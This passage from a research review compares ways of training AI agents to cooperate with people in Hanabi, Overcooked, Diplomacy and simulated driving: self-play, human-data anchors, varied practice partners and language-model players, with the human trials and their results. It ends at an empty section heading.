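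The two imitations are also based on different human players. Some of the H-Group conventions that the proxies learned happen to resemble level 4's. Fukushima and Puphal, apparently the only other researchers to have published work using the challenge's games, found that 31.5% of plays in those games came straight after a colour hint about the played card, compared with 21.6% after a rank hint. Level 5 of off-belief learning favours colour hints even more strongly. Level 4 scored about seven points more with Color Bot than with Rank Bot, so it might have scored much lower with a community that preferred rank hints.

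Pairing level 4 with the plain clones that the proxies started from would help separate these explanations. If level 4 also scored about 21 with the clones, the shared conventions would matter most, whereas a score nearer 17 would mean that the extra training matters most.

Human data seemed to give a seven-point advantage when the partners were clones, but that advantage shrinks to 1.5 points with the sturdier proxies. The advantage with real people therefore depends partly on how often they make fatal mistakes with an unfamiliar partner.

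### Are the proxies too good at surviving?

Real players on Hanab Live lose far more often than the proxies do. Fukushima and Puphal compared the challenge's open games with their own sample of 425 games from the same site. The open games average about 23.4 points, none scored below 13, and none ended with a third lost life. Their own sample averages 18.52, and 87 of its games, about one in five, scored below 13. Most of those 87 were presumably losses counted as zero. If they weren't, the remaining 338 games would have to average far less than the challenge's games.

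The organisers drew the open games from the full collection, so that collection must contain very few lost games. The proxies therefore learned from games that had gone well, and further training taught them to avoid the losses that remained. The plain clones failed about as often as real pairs do, though probably for different reasons.

Earlier trials with people also suggest that agents score higher with the proxies than they would with people. The self-play agent in the 2020 trial with a board game club would have averaged at most 3.75 under strict scoring, while the challenge's self-play agent averages 10.16 with the proxies. The comparison is loose because the agents were different and the club members were less skilled than Hanab Live's regular players.

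Choosing games by final score also removes some of the signals that off-belief agents can't read. In the unselected sample, 2.64% of plays came straight after a colour hint about a different card, compared with 1.08% in the challenge's games, or about one such play every four games. This favours level 4, because real partners would send it more of these signals than the selected games contain. Clones trained on small data sets lose these signals, and nobody has measured whether the proxies kept them.

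### What the organisers checked

Dizdarević and colleagues offer evidence that the proxies play like people. The proxies cooperate well with the clones they came from and predict held-out human moves almost as well as the clones do. They know about as much as people do about the cards they play, and they give hints about as often. In two-player games, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could give one, and the two proxies did so on 45% and 48%.

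The organisers also annotated one game between proxies move by move. They judged that 58 of its 66 moves (88%) followed the H-Group's conventions, and described the mistakes as human-like. Some do look like mistakes a person would make by confusing two rules. But midway through the game, one player failed three turns in a row to play a blue 3 that its partner had signalled. An experienced person would probably have noticed by the second turn.

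All of these checks use human records, the clones, or games between proxies. In the challenge, the proxies play with unfamiliar agents whose hints may mean something quite different. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that a proxy will adjust, because it uses the whole game so far and can detect that its partner follows another convention. But its training offered little chance to learn this, since the people in the records shared most of their conventions and each proxy played only with a copy of itself during self-play. Its response to an unfamiliar hint is therefore largely an extrapolation, and the scores of agents with unusual conventions depend on it most.

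The organisers acknowledge that only games with people can finally validate the proxies, and leave those games to future work. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory study already supports one of the leaderboard's rankings, since people scored higher with off-belief agents than with Other-Play agents, but the rankings that bear on human data have no support from games with people.

The full-data BR-BC agent's score could fall the most in a test with people, because the agent trained with a clone of the collection that also produced the proxies, and so practised with something very like its test partners. The BR-BC agent that Hu and colleagues tested in 2022 scored two points less with experts than with its clone, and over six points less with a mixed group of strangers. A two-point loss with people would put the full-data agent below level 4's present score. Level 4 would probably lose points too, so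 it is uncertain which would score higher with people.

### Good predictors can be bad partners

The second part of the challenge measures how well each agent predicts people's moves. Level 4 has a cross-entropy loss of 1.33 per move, worse than the small clone's 0.86. A loss of 1.33 means Level 4 typically gives the person's actual move a probability of about 26% (e to the power −1.33), compared with about 42% for the clone and about 58% for the proxies.

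This is a good result for level 4, which has never seen a human game. Fictitious Co-Play has a loss of 3.52 and Other-Play 7.81, both worse than the 3.0 for guessing evenly. Level 4's similarity to human play fits its high score, but across the other agents, how well an agent predicts people is a poor guide to how well it cooperates with them. The small clone predicts people best of the agents that kept to the data limit, yet it is the worst partner. BR-BC has a loss of 10.82 but scores 17 points more than the clone.

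One reason is that strict scoring penalizes rare disasters more heavily than prediction loss does. A clone that plays sensibly for 60 turns and then loses the last life has made only a few bad predictions, but its team scores zero. The loss also depends heavily on confidence. If an agent gives a person's move a probability of one in a million, that move adds 13.8 to the total, even if the agent's own choice was equally good. BR-BC's preferred move matches the person's about a quarter of the time, so its loss is enormous partly because it gives the person's move such a low probability the rest of the time.

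For a partner in Hanabi, matching people's moves matters less than choosing moves they can interpret and understanding theirs. The challenge's second part doesn't measure either skill directly.

### Entries that are missing

Level 1 would probably have done much worse than level 4. Fukushima and Puphal paired level 1 agents with level 5 agents from every combination of five training runs, and the pairs averaged 18.62 points. Level 1 scores about 21 with a copy of itself. Levels 2 to 5 play well together, and even level 2 with level 5 averages 22.84.

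The trouble with level 1 comes largely from its hints. When level 5 plays a card straight after a colour hint about it from level 1, the play fails 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when the hint comes from another level 5 agent. Level 5 treats the hint as a signal to play the card, but level 1 doesn't always use it that way.

The proxies learned from people who read colour hints much as level 5 does. If the proxies also react to level 1 much as level 5 does, level 1 would score about 19 in the challenge, roughly the same as the BR-BC agent that had 1,000 human games. So perhaps 1,000 games are enough to match purely grounded play, and several times as many are needed to match the hierarchy built on it. Level 1's score is a guess based on games between programs, but the organisers could easily check it because trained level 1 agents are public.

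The three-player contest had no off-belief agent because the organisers didn't have the weights of a trained one. Forkel and colleagues have since trained three-player agents up to level 4, with each training run taking more than 240 hours of computing. Such an agent might not repeat the two-player success. With Clone Bot, the three-player hierarchy beat Other-Play by less than two points, and its higher levels barely improved on level 1. But BR-BC with 1,000 games scored only 11.89 with three players, which is much easier to beat than its two-player score of 19.41.

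None of the organisers' entries combines the two approaches. The organisers could have adjusted level 4 with the 1,000 games, for instance by training it with a small penalty for moves that people seldom make. Level 4 can already play and shares the most common conventions, so it would only have to learn habits such as predictable discards from the records. This would show whether a small amount of human data improves an agent that already has a grounded base.

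## What do Overcooked, Diplomacy and driving show about the need for human data?

In the Hanabi challenge, an off-belief agent beat agents trained on a little human data and lost to one trained on a lot. This may be because human data matters most where success depends on arbitrary conventions. Practice can teach an agent that a team needs some convention, but not which of several equally good ones people have settled on. If that explanation is right, human data should help a lot in tasks where people have many arbitrary habits and only a little where they have few. Researchers have trained agents with and without human data for the cooking game Overcooked, the war game Diplomacy and simulated traffic, which differ widely in how many such habits people have.

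### Overcooked with a cloned partner

In the research version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks move around a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, so good partners divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

Some of the cooks' choices are arbitrary. In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, a narrow corridor runs around a central counter, and the cooks block each other unless they go around it in the same direction. But both cooks can see the whole kitchen. Off-belief learning changes what agents infer about hidden cards from past actions, so with nothing hidden it amounts to ordinary self-play. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, rejected a closely related technique for this reason. Overcooked therefore can't test grounded play.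 Researchers who want to avoid using human data in Overcooked have instead trained agents with many partners or in many kitchens.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) made the case for human data in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They recorded 12 to 17 usable games between people in each of five Overcooked kitchens. They used half of the recordings to build a clone that served as a training partner, and the other half to build a human proxy for testing. Their main agent, BR-BC, trained with itself at first and then increasingly with the clone. They compared it with a self-play agent and an agent from a small population that had trained together.

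Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each with only one of the agents. BR-BC scored more than both rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against the population). In some kitchens, a person paired with the BR-BC agent scored significantly more than two people did.

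The self-play agent had rigid habits. In one kitchen it used only the top pot, and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring it kept colliding with people until they gave way. BR-BC used both pots and often followed the person's choice of route. Its advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people learned to work around the other agents' habits and the proxy couldn't.

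Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the clone's varied behaviour helped more than its resemblance to people. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent that practises with it sees more situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the population-trained agent had the same problems as the self-play agent, but that population had only three members. They also predicted that self-play might work better if the agent had to cope with arbitrary kitchens. Later experiments followed up both ideas.

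### A varied group of partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind tested the first idea with Fictitious Co-Play, a method later used in the Hanabi challenge. They trained 32 self-play agents separately and kept three frozen versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. These 96 partners were likely to include cooks that went clockwise and cooks that went anticlockwise, and the unfinished versions stood in for less skilled people. Because the partners never adapted, the agent that practised with them had to adapt to them.

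In the trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing sequence of agents and earned ten cents per soup. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with BR-BC (t = 7.8), with agents from a population trained together (t = 8.2) or with a self-play agent (t = 12.3). BR-BC again beat self-play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to BR-BC, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047).

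Removing the partly trained partners from training cut the agent's deliveries per game from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human proxy and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. An agent trained only with experts apparently doesn't learn how to respond when its partner stands still or makes a mistake.

However, the comparison with BR-BC was not a strong test of human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and trained the clone on half of that data, about ten minutes of play by two people. Carroll and colleagues had about three times as much. Training with varied partners therefore beat only a very small amount of human data, and it took far more computing, since each of the 32 partners trained for a billion steps.

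### How many conventions do people use?

Separate training runs may settle on similar habits, so Sarkar and colleagues trained a series of conventions, each of which had to score well with its own copy and badly with the earlier ones. On its own, this procedure produces agents that sabotage games with unfamiliar partners instead of finding a new way to cook. An agent can open with an odd move, such as putting a plate in a strange place, and spoil the game if its partner doesn't respond as expected.

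CoMeDi prevents agents from sabotaging games with unfamiliar partners by starting some practice games with a mixture of moves from familiar and unfamiliar partners, then switching to a familiar partner without warning. The agent can no longer tell from an odd opening whether to cooperate, so it loses points if it sabotages the game.

Twenty-five people played in Coordination Ring with an agent that had learned eight such conventions. They averaged 3.68 with it, 2.08 with a self-play agent and 3.25 with an expert human partner. The researchers checked which of the eight conventions each person's games resembled most. Twenty people's games were closest to the first, which an ordinary self-play run had produced. Three people's were closest to the eighth and two people's to the third.

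In this kitchen, simulation alone found conventions close to what people do. But nobody followed one convention throughout, and the self-play agent scored worst, even though most people's habits were closest to its own. Knowing the most popular convention was evidently not enough, because an agent also had to cope when its partner departed from it.

### A second soup changes the order

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared both approaches in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can carry onions around a loop or pass them over the central counter. Multi-strategy Counter is based on the same kitchen but adds tomatoes, so the cooks must also agree on which soup to make, and one wrong ingredient can ruin a dish.

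The researchers also introduced GAMMA, a new source of practice partners. A neural network compresses each recorded game into 16 numbers that describe a player's style and skill, and learns to reproduce the player's moves from them. New combinations of these numbers produce new partners, including some that fall between the recorded players. The recorded games can come from programs, people or both. When both are used, the network first learns from simulated games, then adjusts to a few dozen human games, and finally generates partners whose numbers are close to those of people.

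Eighty people took part, and the table gives their average scores with the main agents. MEP, or Maximum Entropy Population, resembles Fictitious Co-Play but rewards practice partners for behaving differently from one another.

| Agent | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi | No | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| MEP | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
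| MEP with generated partners | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| BR-BC | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| BR-BC with generated partners | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Combined version | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

BR-BC scored 23 points less than MEP in the first kitchen and 21 points more in the second. The claim about conventions predicts this, because the second kitchen adds an arbitrary choice that ruins the soup if the partners disagree. The CoMeDi agents never learned to use tomatoes, so they could not help a person who wanted to use them.

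The reversal may also have happened because BR-BC relied on a poor clone in Counter Circuit, where Carroll and colleagues had found that clones were very poor models of people. Human data was also not the only remedy in the second kitchen. MEP used generated partners and no human games, and it scored 88.3, slightly more than BR-BC.

The combined version had the highest average in both kitchens. It beat the best agent without human data by 10.0 points in Counter Circuit and 4.8 in the other. Given the standard errors, the first lead is probably real, but the second could be due to chance. A few dozen human games seem to add a little even to a varied set of simulated partners.

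Fictitious Co-Play scored half as much as BR-BC in Counter Circuit, which contradicts the 2021 result. Liang and colleagues used eight self-play agents instead of 32, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Strouse and colleagues reduced their own group to eight, deliveries with the proxy fell only from 10.6 to 9.1. The clone was also better this time because it had more human games to learn from. The 2021 agent also learned all five kitchens at once, while the later one probably specialised in one.

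If practice partners all train to maximise the score, even a varied group will include none that stick to a worse recipe. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes, although onion soup is the better choice. A Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions anyway and produces a worthless mixture. The paper proposes adding practice partners with such preferences, but someone must then guess what people might prefer. Records of human games could show some of these preferences directly.

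### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested the second idea from 2019. They trained a single agent in self-play but kept changing the kitchen, drawing from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. A habit such as "always use the top pot" is useless if the pots keep moving, so the agent has to learn more general ways of cooperating.

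Eighty people played with it in two kitchens it had not trained in. They scored more than with a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had trained in those same kitchens (p < 0.001), but less than with E3T, a self-play method that makes the practice partner partly random and also learns to predict its moves. Even so, people rated the agents trained in many kitchens as the better partners and collided with them less often. Self-play can therefore produce agents that suit people if the training environments vary enough, as Carroll and colleagues had suspected.

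Some arbitrary choices remain even when the kitchens vary. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a task in which two agents score only when they stop at the same one of two goals. With an unfamiliar partner and unfamiliar goal positions, the agent trained by the 2025 method scored about half as much as one that had also practised with varied partners. The researchers then applied the combined method to Overcooked, adding a component that predicts what will happen next, which requires anticipating the partner. In a trial with 73 people, this version scored significantly more than five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and the 2025 method.

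Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get varied partners more efficiently. They penalise a practice partner for coming close to a chosen situation, such as standing in a particular spot, so that it finds another way to do the job. They tested this on a task in which four agents can divide four destinations in 24 ways. Agents from separate training runs averaged 957 points together, out of a possible 990 or so, compared with 236 for Fictitious Co-Play. In all five Overcooked kitchens, 40 people scored more with agents trained this way than with those trained by any rival method.

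Larger teams have received less attention. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) ran what they believe is the first Overcooked study in which an agent joins two people. Their method rewards practice partners for actions that give teammates something useful to do next, then trains the agent to steer a team towards the patterns that scored best. With 30 participants, it outperformed methods that rely on partner variety alone.

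These results make a good case that agents can become useful kitchen partners without human records. They are weaker evidence on whether records would have helped further, because the trials by Jha and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues included no agent trained with a partner cloned from human play. The only direct comparisons with people are still those of 2019, 2021 and 2024, which used human data from at most a few dozen games per kitchen.

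### Diplomacy and the choice of allies

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territory. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended position succeeds only with support from another unit, which often belongs to another player. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk, so they have to show their intentions through their orders.

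A simpler game shows why this produces many incompatible equilibria. Alice, Bob and Carol each secretly name one of the others, and any two who name each other get a point each. If Alice and Bob always name each other, neither can gain by switching, and Carol can't break up the pair on her own. Alliances between Alice and Carol or between Bob and Carol are just as stable. An agent that has learned to name Bob when playing as Alice gets nothing if Bob and Carol are used to naming each other. Diplomacy has 21 possible pairs of allies, and the players also need a shared understanding of which orders signal friendship.

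*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA without human data. DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, where there are no allies to find. In the seven-player game it became strong among copies of itself, but a single DORA scored less than an even share against six copies of an agent built on human games. That agent also scored less than an even share against six DORAs. The two agents had probably learned different equilibria, because if one had simply been stronger, it should have done well in both matchups.

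Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then kept self-play close to human play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agent, Diplodocus, uses the piKL rule both to predict the other players and to choose its own moves. A single λ can't suit both purposes, because predicting people well requires a larger λ than playing well does.

The solution, *distributional piKL*, gives each player a range of possible λ values instead of one. During planning, the program repeatedly draws a λ for each player, computes how someone with that λ would respond to the others, and averages the results, so its predictions cover both players who mostly follow habit and players who calculate carefully. The agent can choose its own move with a λ from the low end of the range, which lets it play strongly without assuming that others will.

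Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different ranges of λ, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had higher average scores than any other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third in the ratings. DORA also played and scored lower than both.

This is stronger evidence for human data than any of the Overcooked trials, because the agents played among people and Diplodocus extends the kind of self-play that produced DORA. But Diplomacy rewards outplaying other people, so a high score doesn't show that Diplodocus was a good ally. DORA also practised only with copies of itself. An agent trained with many different partners might have done better, even without human data, as such agents did in Overcooked.

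Cicero, which Meta introduced in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), plays the full game, including the conversation between players. It uses piKL to predict the other players' moves and plan its own. A language model trained on human games writes messages that fit the plan. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. The result doesn't show how much the human anchor contributed, since an agent that negotiates in English needs human language data anyway.

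### Driving among recorded cars

Drivers also depend on conventions, but many of these are written down. The law sets which side to drive on, and lane markings and traffic lights settle many other questions. Other conventions are unwritten, such as how small a gap to pull into or when to let someone merge.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers in self-play with a small penalty for departing from an imitation model trained on only 30 minutes of human driving. The drivers reached their destinations 93% of the time, with a collision rate of 3%. They also drove more like people than drivers trained without the penalty, and did better among recorded human traffic, particularly where cars had to interact closely.

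The human partners in that test were replayed logs, so their cars followed the recorded paths whatever the agent did. Replay can expose an agent that drives where people wouldn't expect it, but it can't show a driver braking for the agent, getting confused or changing their mind. The test therefore measures whether an agent fits around human driving, but not whether a person could respond to the agent.

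Later work trained very capable drivers without human demonstrations. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) report in *Building Reliable Sim Driving Agents by Scaling Self-Play* that their agents reached 99.8% of their goals in 10,000 unfamiliar traffic scenes, and collided or drove off the road in fewer than 0.8% of cases. These agents shared the road with copies of themselves, so the result shows that they drive well but not that they are compatible with human drivers.

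*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving agent with far more practice, 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation. The program rewarded the simulated cars for different things, so the agent met both cautious and aggressive drivers, much as a Fictitious Co-Play agent meets cooks of differing skill. The agent then outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including scenes with recorded human traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. The other road users in these tests were recorded or programmed. The agent also had a map of the lanes and was rewarded for keeping to them, so it didn't have to discover the most important conventions for itself.

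Researchers have continued to use anchored self-play mainly to make simulated traffic realistic. *SPACeR* (Chang et al., 2025) rewarded self-play drivers for moves that were likely under a large model of human driving, and penalised them for diverging from that model. On a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, the drivers scored close to much larger models trained by imitation. This is valuable for testing other driving systems, but again no person drove alongside the agents.

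### How far does the claim hold?

Diplomacy fits the claim best. Its players face many equally stable alliances, and self-play alone produced an agent that was superhuman in the two-player game but fit poorly with the other players in the seven-player game. In Overcooked, the clearest support comes from Liang and colleagues' comparison of two kitchens, in which BR-BC overtook MEP once the cooks had to agree on a soup. Driving is compatible with the claim but barely tests it, because the map and the rewards supply the main conventions and none of the partners were human.

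Overcooked also suggests that the need for human data depends on how hard mistakes are to repair, as well as on the number of arbitrary conventions. A cook who finds the corridor blocked loses only a few seconds by turning around. A Hanabi player who misreads a hint may lose the game, and in Diplomacy a failed alliance can leave a player exposed for many turns. Practice with varied partners teaches an agent to notice a mismatch and adjust, which works best when mismatches are visible and easy to correct. Human data should therefore be most valuable where conventions are arbitrary and a wrong guess is hard to repair.

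That version of the claim is still partly conjecture, because the three settings differ in much besides their conventions, including the number of players, the quality of the clones and the amount of computing. A better test would stay within one game and change only the number of equally good conventions or the penalty for a mismatch, with the same people playing with both kinds of agent. The second soup in Overcooked comes closer to such a test, but two kitchens are too few to separate the effect of a new convention from that of a better clone.

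## Can language models replace records of human play?

Human records seem to matter most where conventions are arbitrary and mistakes are hard to repair, but few tasks come with 240,000 recorded games. People also write down their conventions, as the H-Group does in its public manual. A large language model is trained on a vast amount of human text, so it may already have learned such conventions. If so, it could supply an agent's anchor policy or play the game itself.

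Only one published test of these ideas, a 2023 trial with ten participants, seems to involve people. Later studies pair language models with human proxies or with other models.

### An instruction as the anchor

In Hu and Sadigh's method, instructRL, a person describes in a sentence or two how the agent should play. A language model uses this description to assign a probability to each action. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to score higher, with a penalty for departing from those probabilities.

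They first tried it on a game with five balls, some worth 1 point and the rest worth −1. Alice sees the values and says a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see them, and either picks up a ball or ends the game. Any ball he takes is worth −1 from then on. Most people would expect Bob to take the ball Alice names and to stop when she repeats a number. Ordinary self-play reached perfect scores with codes that nobody would guess. With the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten training runs learned the code most people would expect. The instruction doesn't mention stopping, and GPT-J, the small language model they used, couldn't determine when Bob should stop, so the agent learned that part by trial and error.

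Hanabi needed a cruder anchor, because no language model of the time played it well. Hu and Sadigh gave GPT-3.5 the instruction and the partner's last move, then asked whether the player should take a particular action. The action gets ℓ(a) = 1 if "yes" was a likelier answer than "no", and 0 otherwise. The anchor is

p(a) = exp(β · ℓ(a)) / Σ_b exp(β · ℓ(b)),

where β sets how much the answers count. During training the agent favours the action with the highest Q(a) + λ · log p(a). The logarithm is larger by exactly β for a "yes" action than for a "no" action, so the language model contributes nothing more than a bonus of λβ points for the actions it approves. It never saw the rules, the stacks or any earlier move.

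One instruction was to play cards whose colour the partner named, and to give colour hints. The other used rank instead of colour. Experienced players often reserve one kind of hint for cards to play and the other for cards to save, so either habit is reasonable. Training began from a level 1 off-belief policy, so the written convention was added to a purely grounded policy. The trained agents strongly favoured the kind of hint in their instructions. They averaged 23.8 and 23.9 points with copies of themselves, and almost as much with agents from other training runs.

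### Ten people, three games each

Each participant played three games in random order. One was with an agent trained without an instruction, one was with an instructed agent whose instruction the participant had not seen, and one was with the other instructed agent after the participant had read its instruction. Lost games scored zero. The last column follows from the other two.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost | Average in the other games |
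|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 9.80 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Each row covers only ten games, but the gap of 10.9 points is large relative to the standard errors of 3.23 and 2.18. Nearly all of the gap comes from games that the pair didn't lose.

The second and third rows involve the same two agents, but the person's knowledge changed. Training an agent with an instruction brought no visible benefit until its human partner read the instruction. The trial is therefore good evidence for explaining an agent's convention in advance, much as H-Group players agree on theirs before a game. It provides little evidence that a language model can be used to predict what strangers will do, because the knowledge of human habits came from Hu and Sadigh, who wrote the instructions.

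Nobody in the trial was given a description of the uninstructed agent's habits, though one might also have helped. Those habits would have been hard to describe in a sentence, because the agent used a mix of colour and rank hints to point out playable cards. The best argument for instructRL may be that it produces agents whose play a person can describe.

A new instruction also requires new training. When Hu and Sadigh added the language model's preferences during play to an agent that had already been trained, the agent scored lower when playing with a copy of itself and played hardly any better with the instructed agents.

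No published trial seems to have repeated instructRL with people, or with a newer language model. People still steer agents with written conventions, but in simpler ways. In a Hanabi league run by Softmax, for example, entrants can compete just by writing their conventions into a prompt for the language model Claude. The league ranks entries against one another, so its rankings don't measure how well any of them would play with people.

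### DeepSeek-R1 and the human proxies

For their 2025 challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues let a language model choose the moves itself. They paired their human proxies with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and had no special training for Hanabi. One version of the prompt described only the current state of the game, and the other added a description of the H-Group's conventions, which the proxies follow.

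| | Game state only | With the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, average | 5.43 | 9.91 |
| Two players, median | 0 | 0 |
| Three players, average | 14.38 | 14.62 |
| Three players, median | 18 | 18 |

A median of zero means at least half the two-player games ended when the players lost their third life. When the prompt included the conventions, the other games must have averaged at least 19.8 points, so DeepSeek-R1 usually either did well or failed completely.

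Each figure comes from only 100 games, against 1,000 for the other entrants. Because games tended to score either zero or about 20, the standard error is roughly one point. DeepSeek-R1's gain of 4.5 points from the conventions in two-player games is therefore probably real, but its gain of 0.24 with three players is too small to distinguish from chance. Its three-player average was the highest among entrants that kept to the data limit, but its lead of 0.6 over anchored self-play could easily be luck. With two players, the level 4 off-belief agent scored 21.04 without a manual or any human games.

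Reading a partner's conventions evidently helps, but it didn't make DeepSeek-R1 a reliable partner. These scores come from an early reasoning model, though, and newer models have played Hanabi since.

### Seventeen models and their copies

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. Every team consisted of copies of the same model, except for one mixed pairing. Each model played ten games at each team size. Teams that lost their last life kept their points.

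The researchers varied how much help the models got. The shortest prompt gave the visible cards and what each player had learned directly from hints. A fuller one listed every colour and rank each card could still have, and included general strategy advice and an instruction to work out probabilities. With the fuller prompt, the best reasoning models averaged about 15 to 18 points. Grok-3-mini reached 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four. Ramesh and colleagues put experienced human players at about 18 to 23.

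The models' results depend heavily on how the researchers scored and prompted them. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games with its own copy and 5.43 with the human proxies. But only the first figure includes points from lost games, so the gap can't measure how much harder it is to play with an imitated human. The same model had scored only 6 points in two-player games on an earlier benchmark.

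Prompts changed the models' habits as well as their scores. With the short prompt, o4-mini discarded only when the team had no hint tokens left, but it discarded more often with the longer prompt. This complicates using a model to stand in for human habits, since two developers could build noticeably different partners from the same model. The longer prompt also lowered the scores of most models that don't reason before answering, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose score fell by about four points on average.

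In a third version, which is closer to how people play, the models had to keep their own notes on what everyone knew. Average scores fell by about 1.2 points for o3 and 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the gap between models and people therefore comes from difficulty keeping track of this information and has little to do with conventions.

Each mixed team had one Grok-3-mini player and o4-mini in the remaining seats. Their average score fell between those of the two unmixed teams, and it did not collapse the way scores do when self-play agents are paired with strangers. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single pairing of models that had the same prompt.

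Language models can also produce records of play for training. Ramesh and colleagues used move ratings from games played by o3 to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning. Its score with the fuller prompt rose by 7.5 points, to roughly 12. A version trained to imitate o3 and Grok-3-mini learned to hint at 1s early and then play them, as many people do. But a model trained on machine play may also pick up habits that people don't share.

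### The pet game without training

Hanabi scores depend on memory and planning as well as cooperation. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on simpler games to isolate cooperation, including the pet game from the off-belief experiments. In that game, Alice can either signal with a light or make the grounded choice of showing Bob the pet, which earns 5 points. The prompt told the models that they would play with independently developed partners and should choose accordingly.

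Many models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro always turned the light on for a cat. In one recorded game it acknowledged in its written reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, but still went for the 10 points. Its partner, GPT-5.2, called "on means dog" the natural reading and guessed wrong. If human writing contained a settled convention for the light, models trained on so much of it should agree. Their disagreement suggests that it contains none, and that the models often fail to recognise this.

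Newer models are not consistently better. The table shows how often three of them, playing Alice, chose to show the pet, with a column for each amount of reasoning the researchers allowed. In almost all the remaining cases, the model used the light.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

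The older GPT-5.2 showed the pet about 75% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always showed it. GPT models showed the pet more often when the signal was described as a red or blue light instead of a light that was on or off. GPT-5.2 showed the pet only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was a copy of itself, although its copies had no consistent code to rely on.

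A short written principle fixed the problem in this game: models should reject any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that an equivalent convention could replace. Four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored exactly 5 in every pairing, though each pairing played only five games. The principle has roughly the same role as a random base policy in off-belief learning. Examples of good cooperation from other games worked less reliably.

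### Shuffled signals

Avoiding every arbitrary code is a disadvantage when partners play more than once. Hayler and colleagues also tested a ten-round version, in which Alice can show Bob a square or a circle to tell him which of two levers is correct. Revealing the lever every round earns 50 points. In a harder version, Alice presses one of two buttons, and a hidden, fixed rule decides which shape Bob sees. Alice never sees the shape and Bob never sees the button, so they can't rely on what the labels suggest.

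They can still build a code. If Alice always presses the same button for the same lever, Bob can guess once and learn from the result what the shape means. He gains or loses 10 points in the first round and gains 10 in each of the other nine, for an average total of 90 points.

The next table gives average totals when the same model played both roles.

| Model | Ordinary signals | Shuffled signals | Shuffled, with the written principle |
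|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 82.01 | 49.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 76.95 | 49.91 |

Only signalling can bring a total above 50, so the models kept using conventional signals after the shuffle and usually established a code during the game. Grok 4.1 Fast fell below the grounded total in 8% of games and GPT-5.2 in 14%. With the written principle, the models went back to revealing the lever almost every time, which lowered their totals by 27 to 32 points. Without the principle, language models can adapt to a partner during play, at least in a game this small, which off-belief agents can't do.

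The researchers also asked models to write a complete program for playing each game. These programs often chose codes by alphabetical order, which is fragile because translation can change the order. For example, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Katze" comes after "Hund" in German. When programs written by different models played together, they averaged 25 points with ordinary signals and 51 with shuffled ones. The difference is uncertain, but shuffling may have forced the programs to learn from results instead of relying on the labels.

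### Which human conventions do the models share?

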